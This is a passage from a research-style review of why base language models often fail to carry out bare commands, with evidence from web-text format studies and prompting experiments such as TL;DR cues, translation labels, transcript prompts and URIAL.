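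The effect also appears in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, repeated copies of the sentence "Answer is A". The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found strong self-reinforcement in every size of LLaMA and OPT, another model family, even with strings of random tokens. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads.

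### Which observations separate the two accounts

The 0.02% figure is weaker evidence against the document account than it seems. It gives the frequency of repeated sentences in general, but once a sentence has appeared three times, the relevant figure is how often it appears a fourth time. Few documents repeat a sentence that often, and those that do, such as song lyrics, boilerplate and spam, probably tend to repeat it again. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. They infer that models learn to repeat by fitting the training data.

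In some settings, copying is exactly what a perfect predictor would do. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) includes an experiment on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with transition probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence. The Bayesian probability that token b follows token a is

(α + N_ab) / (Vα + N_a)

where N_ab is how often b has followed a so far, N_a is how often anything has followed a, V is the number of possible tokens, and α is a constant that reflects the prior. With ten possible tokens and α = 0.5, the probability starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.44 once b has followed a three times out of three, and to 0.82 after twenty out of twenty. The study models one of two ways that Transformers infer a task with predictors of this type. Such a predictor would look self-reinforcing although it makes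 the best possible use of the evidence.

The accounts therefore make many of the same predictions about how a list continues, so the start of the list is more useful for telling them apart. At the end of a single command, an induction head can contribute little because the context contains no earlier command for it to match. A general tendency to reuse words could still make "Explain" more likely, but it does not explain why GPT-3 then produced new topics of the right sort.

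Text that belongs to a page but does not occur in the prompt is even harder for the repetition account to explain. GPT-3's multiple-choice options are one example, and the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a clearer one. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", Ministral-3-8B-Base, which Mistral AI released in December 2025, continued as if on a homework-help website, with usernames, user numbers, the dates of the question and its last update, and a heading for the answers. The university suspects that the output is a fragment of the training corpus, which would make it a very literal continuation of a document. The university ran each of its four prompts only three times, at a temperature of 0.1, so its results do not establish how common such outputs are. It also describes the base model getting stuck in loops of similar questions, which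 fits the repetition account.

Sensible continuation and plain copying can both contribute to one output. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, a public corpus, cut each to 50 characters, and had the base model Pythia-1.4b continue them greedily. It fell into loops in 82% of cases. One prompt was a line advertising a free download of a Justice League film. The model wrote a similar line for a Mortal Kombat title, then repeated that line. Changing the title is a sensible way to continue a page of download links, but repeating the new line is plain copying.

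Mahaut and Franzon then compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops they induced by putting the repeated passage in the prompt twice. Two attention heads promoted repetition in both cases, but after ordinary text they reached full strength about two cycles later. They suggest that the first repetitions come from another process and then trigger copying. Many heads each contributed a little to the loops after ordinary text, while a few heads accounted for most of the effect in the induced ones. Although these prompts were not commands, a list of commands could develop similarly, with the document shaping the first new line and copying contributing more to each line after it.

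A tendency to repeat text better explains some of GPT-2's failures in the Turking Test, such as when it repeated a sentence instead of giving one of its letters. Few documents ask for a letter and then print the sentence again and again. Hewitt and colleagues also found a repetition penalty useful as one of their three hand-written rules.

A base model's behaviour depends on more than its size and training corpus. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m are nearly the same size and were both trained on the Pile, but Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125m from 5%. The test provides little evidence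 about commands, however, because just nine tokens of preceding text can change the results greatly.

A more direct test of the accounts would be to disable a base model's induction heads and then give it bare commands. If it still wrote new exam questions and homework pages, copying could not be their main source. If it stopped writing them, the result would be harder to interpret, because induction heads also support in-context learning, so disabling them might damage the model's ability to recognize the document as well as its ability to copy.

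## What follows a command in web text

If a base model continues the kind of document a command seems to come from, its output depends on what usually follows commands in such documents. Commands appear online in a few familiar formats, which differ in who gives the command, who should carry it out and what text comes next. The examples below are typical wordings, not quotations.

| Format | Example | Who addresses whom | What usually comes next |
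|---|---|---|---|
| Exam paper or worksheet | "Describe two causes of soil erosion. (4 marks)" | Teacher to student | The next question |
| List of writing prompts | "Write about a door that will not stay shut." | Teacher or blogger to writers | Another prompt |
| Recipe or how-to page | "Whisk the eggs until pale." | Author to reader | The next step |
| Question-and-answer thread | "Please explain why my bread collapses." | One user to strangers | Answers, counter-questions, jokes, complaints |
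| FAQ page | "How do I return an item?" | A company to itself, in a customer's voice | The answer, then another question |
| Crowdwork guidelines | "Write three questions about the paragraph." | Researcher to paid worker | More rules, perhaps a worked example |
| Software documentation | "Restart the server." | Developer to user | The next step, or code to type |
| Chat log | "Send me the address." | One person to another | A reply, usually after a name or a time |

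Question threads, FAQ pages and chat logs usually contain a response. In the other five formats, the answer is normally somewhere else, or the reader is meant to act without writing a reply.

### Answers on another page, or none at all

Exam questions can appear without answers because students write on a separate sheet and the teacher keeps the mark scheme. A worksheet may leave blank space under each question, but the space usually disappears when a program extracts the page's text, so one question directly follows another. GPT-3's multiple-choice options would fit on such a page. Some sites print exam questions with solutions, and many textbooks work through one problem before leaving the rest to the student. The same command can therefore appear with or without an answer.

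Lists of writing prompts are even less likely to include answers, because they are meant to get the reader to write. GPT-3's extra story assignments in French read like entries in such a list. Exceptions include a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others reply with stories. Crowdworkers type their answers into a form and the answers end up in a dataset, so a public copy of their guidelines contains only the rules and a few examples. GPT-2 wrote roughly the same thing when it continued the SNLI instructions.

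No text can carry out the command "Whisk the eggs until pale." The reader whisks the eggs, and the page continues with another command to the same reader. A text can, however, satisfy a request for a recipe. Hewitt and colleagues use "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" to illustrate that instruction tuning has to teach the model not to go on to ask for a cake recipe. Web pages with a tiramisu recipe rarely include the request. They usually give the name of the dish as a heading, followed by the ingredients.

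In software documentation, as in a recipe, an instruction is usually followed by the next instruction. But manuals also often show a command typed into a terminal, with the computer's output directly below it. In these examples the text does show a command being carried out, but the command is in a formal language and a machine executes it.

In a to-do list, the writer and the addressee are the same person, and the next line is another task. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) describes to-do entries as short imperatives or fragments without a verb, such as "Hotel reservation". Advertising and shop pages are also full of commands, such as "Add to basket" and "Sign up today", which the reader carries out by clicking.

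### Answers on the same page

FAQ pages have the most regular structure of the formats with answers. *A Semantic Web Framework for Automated Smart Assistants* (2020) describes a program that automatically collects questions and answers from them. The program assumes that each answer lies between its question and the next one, and that nearly all the question marks on the page belong to the questions. The second assumption suggests that FAQ entries are rarely phrased as commands.

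The web has a great many FAQ pages. *MFAQ* (2021) extracted 155 million question-and-answer pairs, in many languages, from 24 million pages in Common Crawl, or about six and a half pairs per page. It found them through a tag that web developers add to help search engines recognize FAQs, so it missed every FAQ without the tag. A model trained on such pages learns to follow a question with an answer and the answer with another question. GPT-3's page about eating socks had this layout.

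Chat logs also contain replies, but each line usually starts with a name or a time, which a command typed alone lacks. English speakers also seldom use the imperative to make requests, according to the linguist Stephen Levinson, cited in *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists*. The same paper cites figures showing that only 31.21% of what people said to an entertainment assistant began with a plain verb, which is an upper limit on the share of imperatives. If people usually don't give commands even to a machine built to take them, a bare imperative is better evidence of a worksheet or a set of instructions than of a conversation.

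Forum threads contain the widest range of responses. Someone who posts "Explain the causes of World War I" may get an explanation, a question about what they have read so far, a joke, or a complaint that they should do their own homework. *How did the discussion go* (2018) gives the following breakdown of a collection of about 100,000 Reddit comments:

| Type of comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Answer | 41.5% |
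| Elaboration | 18.8% |
| Question | 17.6% |
| Appreciation | 8.8% |
| Agreement | 5.1% |
| Disagreement | 3.4% |
| Humor | 2.4% |
| Announcement | 2.0% |
| Negative reaction | 1.9% |

Many of the questions and announcements probably open their threads, and answers make up about half of the other comments. Jokes and complaints are rarer than the reputation of forums might suggest. But the figures cover all comments, not just replies to commands, and a blunt demand may well attract more complaints than an ordinary question. GPT-2 must have learned about forums mainly from sites other than Reddit, since WebText left out Reddit threads.

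### Shares of web text by format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much text each format contributes by sorting the pages in 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate its labels and ran it on all the pages. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst.

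The most common formats have little to do with commands. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the corpus, product pages 11.5% and news articles 9.0%. Among the formats in which commands or questions are central, comment sections and discussion forums are nearly as large as news articles, but the other four are much smaller:

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
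| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| FAQ pages | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The last two columns give the shares after a quality filter, a program that scores pages so that developers can train on the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an instruction-tuned model. Question-and-answer forums and FAQ pages, the two question-and-answer formats, together make up 1.2% of the whole corpus, 1.7% after FineWeb-Edu and 3.5% after DCLM-fasttext. Developers can therefore change how often answers follow questions in the training data just by choosing a filter.

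Audio transcripts, which include interviews, court hearings and films, make up 2.5%, about twice as much as the two question-and-answer formats together. This lends some support to Shanahan's guess that a question is more likely to appear in a script with named speakers than directly before a bare answer, but the category also includes lectures and speeches, which have a single speaker.

These figures are a rough guide to the inventory of formats. They measure the amount of text, so a long page counts for more than a short one. Each page has only one label, so a news article with a hundred reader comments may count entirely as news. Wettig and colleagues have no category for exams, lists of writing prompts, crowdwork guidelines or chat logs. Writing prompts would probably count as listicles (articles in the form of a list), which make up 3.1% of the corpus, and some worksheets as tutorials.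 GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from older and differently filtered text, so the shares may have been quite different.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found somewhat lower figures using a different classifier with 25 categories. The classifier labeled 1.8% of the English data as how-to text and 6.5% as interactive discussion. Another 23.6% had several labels, which could include more of both. There was about 2.3 times as much discussion as how-to text in the first study and 3.6 times as much in the second.

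### Extracting commands and answers from a crawl

Researchers have searched web crawls for instructions that come with answers, to use as training data for instruction tuning. For *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to find pages similar to 100,000 exam problems from educational websites. GPT-3.5 then selected some 50,000 of about 600,000 websites as possible sources of instruction data. The researchers trained a better classifier on pages from those sites, ran it over the crawl, and had GPT-4 check the sites again, which left 18 million documents.

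They then asked another model, Qwen-72B, to copy out any questions and answers on each page, or return nothing if there were none. It found natural question-answer pairs in only 30% of the documents, for a total of about 5 million pairs, or roughly one for each page that had any. The model found none in the other 70%, even though those pages had passed several rounds of selection for this kind of content. This figure doesn't directly measure the rate on the web as a whole, which is surely much lower.

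Even the pages with question-answer pairs were messy, with advertisements, markup and boilerplate around the questions. Yue and colleagues saw only limited gains when they trained on the raw documents in a preliminary test. Many of the answers also gave a result without explaining it. The researchers had two models reformat the pairs and fill in missing steps, which produced the final dataset of 10 million pairs. That dataset is therefore much tidier than the text in an ordinary web crawl. *MAmmoTH2* used the pairs for training after pretraining, whereas *FineInstructions* (2026) puts generated pairs into the pretraining data.

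In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) assumed that some web passages would make excellent answers to instructions that nobody had written down, and set out to generate those instructions. Each passage was the text under a heading on a web page. They trained a language model on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer, then ran it on 502,133 passages.

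A second model, trained on the same examples in the usual direction, from instruction to answer, rated each pair of instruction and passage on a five-point scale. After two rounds of rating and retraining, 195,043 pairs (39%) scored at least 4, and 41,821 (8%) scored at least 4.5. Training on the highest-rated pairs made the model better at following instructions, and it improved steadily as their number grew, but training on all the pairs did not help. Because a model gave the ratings, the percentages are only a loose measure of how much web text would serve as a good answer.

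The web has plenty of text that would answer a command but has no command in front of it. For example, a page on descaling a kettle has the heading "How to descale a kettle" and then the steps. A base model trained on such pages learns to write the steps after that kind of heading. Its training text has far fewer examples of steps that follow "Tell me how to descale my kettle", because few authors put such a sentence above their instructions.

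### Demonstrations that contain no command

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues similarly suggested that a model could learn tasks from ordinary pages. They printed six WebText passages in which French and English appear side by side. In one, a speaker uses a French sentence and the English follows in brackets. In others, the translation comes after a phrase such as "which translates as" or "translated to English".

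None of the six passages tells anyone to translate anything. One includes the imperative "consider this question in French", but the reader is only meant to think about the question, and the writer then gives the English version. In each passage, the same author introduces the foreign words and explains them, so the translation follows almost at once. On a worksheet, in contrast, one person writes the page and leaves the translating to someone else.

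WebText, GPT-2's training data, contained few demonstrations of translation. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 MB of French in the 40 GB dataset, about 0.025%. GPT-2 still learned to translate a little. When prompted with example pairs, it scored 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list.

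Their best-known cue came from internet slang. "TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and people put it before a short summary of a long text, often their own. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and took what GPT-2 wrote next as the summary. They scored it with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary:

| Method | Average ROUGE score |
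|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 15.03 |

The cue "TL;DR:" clearly changed what GPT-2 did, although the summaries were barely better than random sentences. It is not a command, and it works because people who type it nearly always write a summary next. "Summarize the article above" asks for the same thing, but it is the kind of sentence that appears on a worksheet, where another question is likely to come next. Radford and colleagues reported no score for a command of that kind, so their experiment does not show how much worse it would have done.

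### The frequency nobody has measured

The most useful figure would be how often web text that follows a command carries it out. No published study seems to have counted this in an open corpus.

*A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions* searched recipes, do-it-yourself manuals and similar texts for phrases such as "don't" and "take care", and found 1,175, or 2.5% of the expressions in the collection. After discarding cases that were not really negative commands, it analysed the wording and purpose of 239, but not what came after them. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* notes that language-processing researchers have paid little attention to imperatives, partly because standard collections such as newspaper articles contain few of them.

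Each format's share of the corpus cannot replace such a count, because some formats contain far more commands than others. Suppose tutorials had 20 commands per 1,000 tokens and question-and-answer forums had 2. Tutorials also take up 4.5 times as much of the corpus as the forums, so they would contain 45 times as many commands, and another step would follow almost all of them. An average over all commands on the web would then mostly describe recipes and how-to pages.

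That average would also predict little about the prompts people actually type, because under the mixture formula only documents that could plausibly contain the prompt carry much weight. The count would therefore have to focus on commands that ask for a piece of writing, such as an explanation, a story or a list, with their results reported separately.

Counting what follows commands in web text looks feasible. Wettig and colleagues released their corpus with its format labels, so a program could pick out the lines that begin with a plain verb. Some of those lines would not be commands, so people would have to check a sample. A language model could then sort what follows each command into answers, further commands, forum replies and other text. The count should also record where on the page each command appears, because a bare prompt has nothing before it, whereas most exam questions and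 recipe steps come after a title and earlier items that show what kind of page it is.

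## Prompts that get a base model to carry out a task

Because a base model continues documents, a user can get it to do a task by writing the start of a document whose natural next part is the wanted output. This text may or may not include the command. In the mixture formula, a good prompt puts most of the probability p(d | x) on kinds of documents that contain the output, and it ends exactly where the output would begin.

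### Four versions of one command

A user could rewrite "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." in four common ways. The wordings here are only illustrations.

| Version | Prompt | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "If a six-year-old asked me about the moon landing, I would say that a long time ago," | The same writer finishes the explanation |
| Labelled field | "Question: How would you explain the moon landing to a six-year-old? Answer:" | An answer, as on an FAQ page |
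| Transcript | A line introducing a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the command after the user's name, then the assistant's name and a colon | The assistant's reply, then the user's next message |
| Few-shot prompt | Several other topics, each with a short explanation for a child, then the moon landing in the same layout | Another explanation of similar length and tone |

A command to a base model can be rewritten as the opening of a sentence for the model to continue. The prompt then reads as the work of one writer who is already explaining something, like the many web pages that explain a topic without a request first. Meta's 2023 FAQ for its first LLaMA models recommended this kind of rewrite.

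OpenAI's *How to work with large language models* gives a similar example, in which the prompt is a quotation followed by "The author of this quote is" instead of a request to name the author. OpenAI cautions that this can take more care and experimentation than a direct instruction. The user has to write part of the answer, and conditions such as "in a few sentences" have no obvious place in it.

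Adding a label such as "Answer:" after a request makes an answer more likely. The earlier probabilities were 0.5 for a request followed by an answer, 0.3 for a list of similar prompts and 0.2 for anything else. Suppose "Answer:" comes next in 10% of the answer documents, 0.1% of the lists and 0.5% of the rest. Once the user types the label, the probability of an answer document rises from 50% to about 97%. A blank is still a possible continuation, because the document could be a worksheet with an empty line for the student.

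A prompt written as a transcript names the next speaker, and its introduction can describe that speaker as helpful, which makes jokes and complaints less likely than in a forum thread. A few-shot prompt relies on repeating a pattern. Each example makes other kinds of documents less probable, as in the theorem of Xie and colleagues.

### What examples added to GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, a one-shot prompt adds one, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The researchers drew the examples at random from the task's training data.

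| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions, % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Translation from French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage, % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 already answered nearly two thirds of the questions without examples, so adding examples helped only modestly. In translation, a single example added 12.5 points. That example was one pair of sentences, which contains so little French that GPT-3 can hardly have learned the language from it.

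To show GPT-3 that LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues turned the one-shot and few-shot versions of the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, in which each example passage ends with a blank, an arrow and the missing word. With many examples, GPT-3 could infer that the answer was exactly one word. With one example, it did worse than on the plain passage, perhaps because a model needs several examples to recognize the pattern. The effect also depended on model size, as the format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%.

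On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options, so it could not write another question instead of answering. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% with no examples, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with many, as expected if examples mainly keep a model on the task. But on OpenBookQA, scored in the same way, examples raised accuracy from 57.6% to 65.4%, so they must sometimes do more than keep the model on the task.

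### Locating a task or teaching it

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the examples in a prompt mostly show a model which of its existing skills to use. They call this task location, as opposed to learning the task from the prompt. If they are right, a prompt without examples should work about as well, as long as it identifies the task clearly.

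They tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, which they assumed had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. In their "simple colon" prompt, the French phrase follows the label "French:", and the next line starts with "English:". The "master translator" prompt describes someone providing a French phrase and ends with the statement that a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They compared both prompts with the format that Brown and colleagues had used.

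| Prompt | Babbage (BLEU) | Curie (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Brown and colleagues' format, 1 example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Brown and colleagues' format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

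On Curie, the two labels alone beat ten examples in the original format by more than five points, and adding ten examples to the labels made almost no difference. Adding one example to the simple colon prompt made it worse. Reynolds and McDonell found in the outputs that the model treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its content into the translation. GPT-2 had made a similar mistake in the Turking Test when it wrote questions about the people in the worked example.

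These results fit task location well, but they come from only one task and two models. On Babbage, the simple colon prompt without examples scored slightly below the ten-shot prompt in the original format. Brown and colleagues had also published scores of 36.4 and 38.3 for models of these sizes with 64 examples, higher than any score in the new experiment. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of API limits. Their other scores in the original format were mostly lower than the published ones, possibly because OpenAI had changed the API.

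With the original zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation. It wrote another French sentence, or blanks and underscores "as if the answer was to be filled in by a student". An average BLEU score mixes these outputs with poor translations. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that the zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be much closer, and perhaps equal, if outputs that weren't attempts at translation were excluded. They did not run that analysis, although it would have been a more decisive test.

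They also showed how to narrow a prompt step by step. Given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, a base model's most common failure is to write more French. Adding a new line after the sentence makes a translation more likely, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" also helps, because it implies that there is only one sentence to translate. The French could still continue after each of these changes, for example if the quotation were a passage with several lines of dialogue. They recommend writing a prompt that is consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with the unwanted ones.

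Describing a familiar situation can also work better than telling a base model how to behave. Reynolds and McDonell warn that asking GPT-3 to point out the user's mistakes may produce a comic dialogue in which one character is always wrong. They recommend writing the prompt as a conversation between a teacher and a student, since readers already expect a teacher to be thorough and correct errors.

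### Transcripts of a conversation with an assistant

The assistant prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) applies the transcript method to requests of any kind. The model reads a conversation with an assistant and writes the assistant's next turn. Unlike the labels for French and English, this layout is the same for every task, so the user needs to change only the last request.

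Giles Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, tried a short version on the four sizes of GPT-2. His introduction described a conversation between a human and a very intelligent bot that always gives a useful reply. The human then asked for a synonym for "bright". Thomas used greedy decoding and generated 23 tokens:

- The smallest model (124 million parameters) repeated the two speakers' labels with nothing after them.
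- The second (355 million) wrote that bright is a synonym for bright.
- The third (774 million) gave the bot a face made of typed symbols, then had the user make the same request again.
- The largest (1.5 billion) wrote rows of question marks for both speakers.

All four models continued the text as a transcript, so the prompt did establish the kind of document, but none supplied a synonym. Thomas then gave the same text to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer base model with fewer parameters than the two largest GPT-2 models. It replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination, which is relevant but doesn't give a synonym for "bright". It then wrote the user's next turn, with nearly the same request, and answered that too. When Thomas wrote the second request himself and asked for an antonym of "complicated", the model answered "simple" and then invented a third question.

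Thomas ran each prompt once, so the outputs are only illustrations. He suspects that the newer model did better because of the amount and quality of its training data. In the same post, he wrote that he had once mistaken OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for a base model because it handled transcripts well, but OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions. Reports that a base model can chat therefore depend on evidence that the model has not been tuned this way.

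### A fixed prompt for any request

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used a longer, more careful prompt to bring some base models level with tuned ones. Their prompt, URIAL, is the same for every request and has 1,011 tokens. It begins by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with the human's text under "# Query:" and the assistant's under "# Answer:". The next few sentences describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and require its answers to be well-structured, detailed and safe.

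Three worked examples follow. In the first, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, suggests talking to someone the user trusts, and recommends going to the authorities if there was a crime. In the second, the user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and in the third, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, usually with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short closing paragraph.

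They compared the methods on 1,000 instructions, of which 800 tested ordinary helpfulness and 200 tested safety. GPT-4 rated the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the others on safety. The averages over the six scores were:

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
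| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The tuned versions are the official ones from Meta and Mistral AI. Even the weakest method used markers to show the model where to begin and end its reply, so the first column does not show results for bare commands.

Much of the improvement came from the style of the examples. Plain examples raised Llama-2-7b's score only from 2.90 to 3.18. Choosing the examples most similar to each new request from 800,000 instructions gave 3.72. The three fixed examples did better than either, although they usually had nothing to do with the request. An assistant's tone and layout seem to be what the base model lacked most, but both raise the scores directly, since two of the six scores are for engagement and clarity. People who compared pairs of outputs agreed with the GPT ratings 87.8% of the time.

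Lin and colleagues designed the prompt after measuring how tuning changes a model's choice of words. They gave 1,000 instructions to a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and recorded its answers under greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

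Most of the remaining tokens expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginnings of refusals. Words that carried the facts of the answer were usually the base model's first choice too. In one case, the tuned model named the Chihuahua in its answer, and the base model also ranked that word first when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's earlier words, which already make the text an assistant's reply, so the 77.7% does not mean that it would write three quarters of the answer unaided. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which largely determine what kind of text follows.

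### How far the fixed prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same prompt on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both replies from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the instructions in the earlier study came from this test.

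| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first reply, the prompt still beat tuning for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, but it did clearly worse than tuning for the newer Llama and GPT-4. The strong results of 2023 may therefore have depended partly on the tuned models available then.

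The second replies were much worse. Lin and colleagues had shown in a case study that a user could append the conversation so far, but they had not scored the results. Zhao and colleagues suspected that second replies were worse because each example in the prompt contained only one exchange. When they extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

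Adding good examples from a set called SkillMix raised first-reply scores up to about 10 to 30 examples, after which the scores levelled off. Searching for the best single example to add raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more brought it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for instruction tuning. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and tuning gave almost identical first replies with up to 50 examples, but tuning kept improving with more examples and gave much better second replies.

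Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding settings partly explain the base model's performance. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score changed a lot at other temperatures, while the tuned model's stayed steady.

One test gave Llama-3.1-8B only the queries or only the answers from the three examples. The queries alone lowered its score from 6.25 to 4.48, while the answers alone raised it to 6.83, almost as high as the complete examples did (6.95). The document account would predict the first result, because a series of unanswered questions looks like a list. The second result supports task location, since three answers without questions can hardly teach a model how to answer.

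The content of the examples still mattered. When Zhao and colleagues paired each query with an answer to a different type of request, the score fell to 3.73. With six examples, complete pairs also scored clearly higher than answers alone, 7.81 against 6.98.

### The practice in 2026

Researchers still use these prompts when they compare base models with tuned ones. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), the models had to make random choices, such as simulating a fair coin flip. The tuned models received only the question, in their chat template, while the base models first received three solved examples because they "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions". Without the examples, a base model that wrote something irrelevant would have looked like one that could not choose at random. Jang and colleagues do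 not report how often the base models failed without examples.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, wanted models to write the human side of a conversation. They explicitly told tuned models to continue as the user, but gave base models only the unfinished dialogue in its natural format. A base model's tendency to write the user's next turn is useful for this purpose. On three collections of conversations, the base models' turns scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a measure of similarity to human text with a maximum of 1, and the tuned models' turns scored substantially lower. The base models sometimes went off topic. To limit this, Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate turns and a tuned model choose among them.

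### Length, wording and stopping

Long prompts use up the context window. URIAL would have filled half of GPT-3's 2,048-token window, and Lin and colleagues mention a 14-example prompt from 2022 that took up about 7,000 tokens. Larger windows have made this less of a problem. A longer prompt also takes more computation for every request, unless the program stores the results for the fixed part and reuses them. It can't do that for examples that are newly chosen each time.

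Small changes in wording can matter as much as examples. On Curie, replacing the original format with two labels raised the score from 18.7 to 33.3 without adding any information about French. A good fixed prompt can be less sensitive to changes. When Lin and colleagues replaced all three of their examples with others in the same style, Mistral-7b's score went from 4.63 to 4.64. Users can rarely tell in advance whether a small change to a prompt will matter, so they have to try several wordings and compare the outputs.

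None of the rewrites reliably makes the model stop. A transcript normally continues with the user's next message, and a few-shot prompt with another example, so the model may keep writing after a correct answer. OpenAI recommends stop sequences, which are strings that make the program end the output as soon as the model writes them. With a transcript, the user's label is an obvious choice, and it would have cut off the questions that Qwen3-0.6B-Base invented. A prompt written as an opening sentence has no such marker, so the user must cut the output at a full stop or a set length, much as Radford and colleagues did with GPT-2's translations and summaries.

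## How the gap led to instruction tuning

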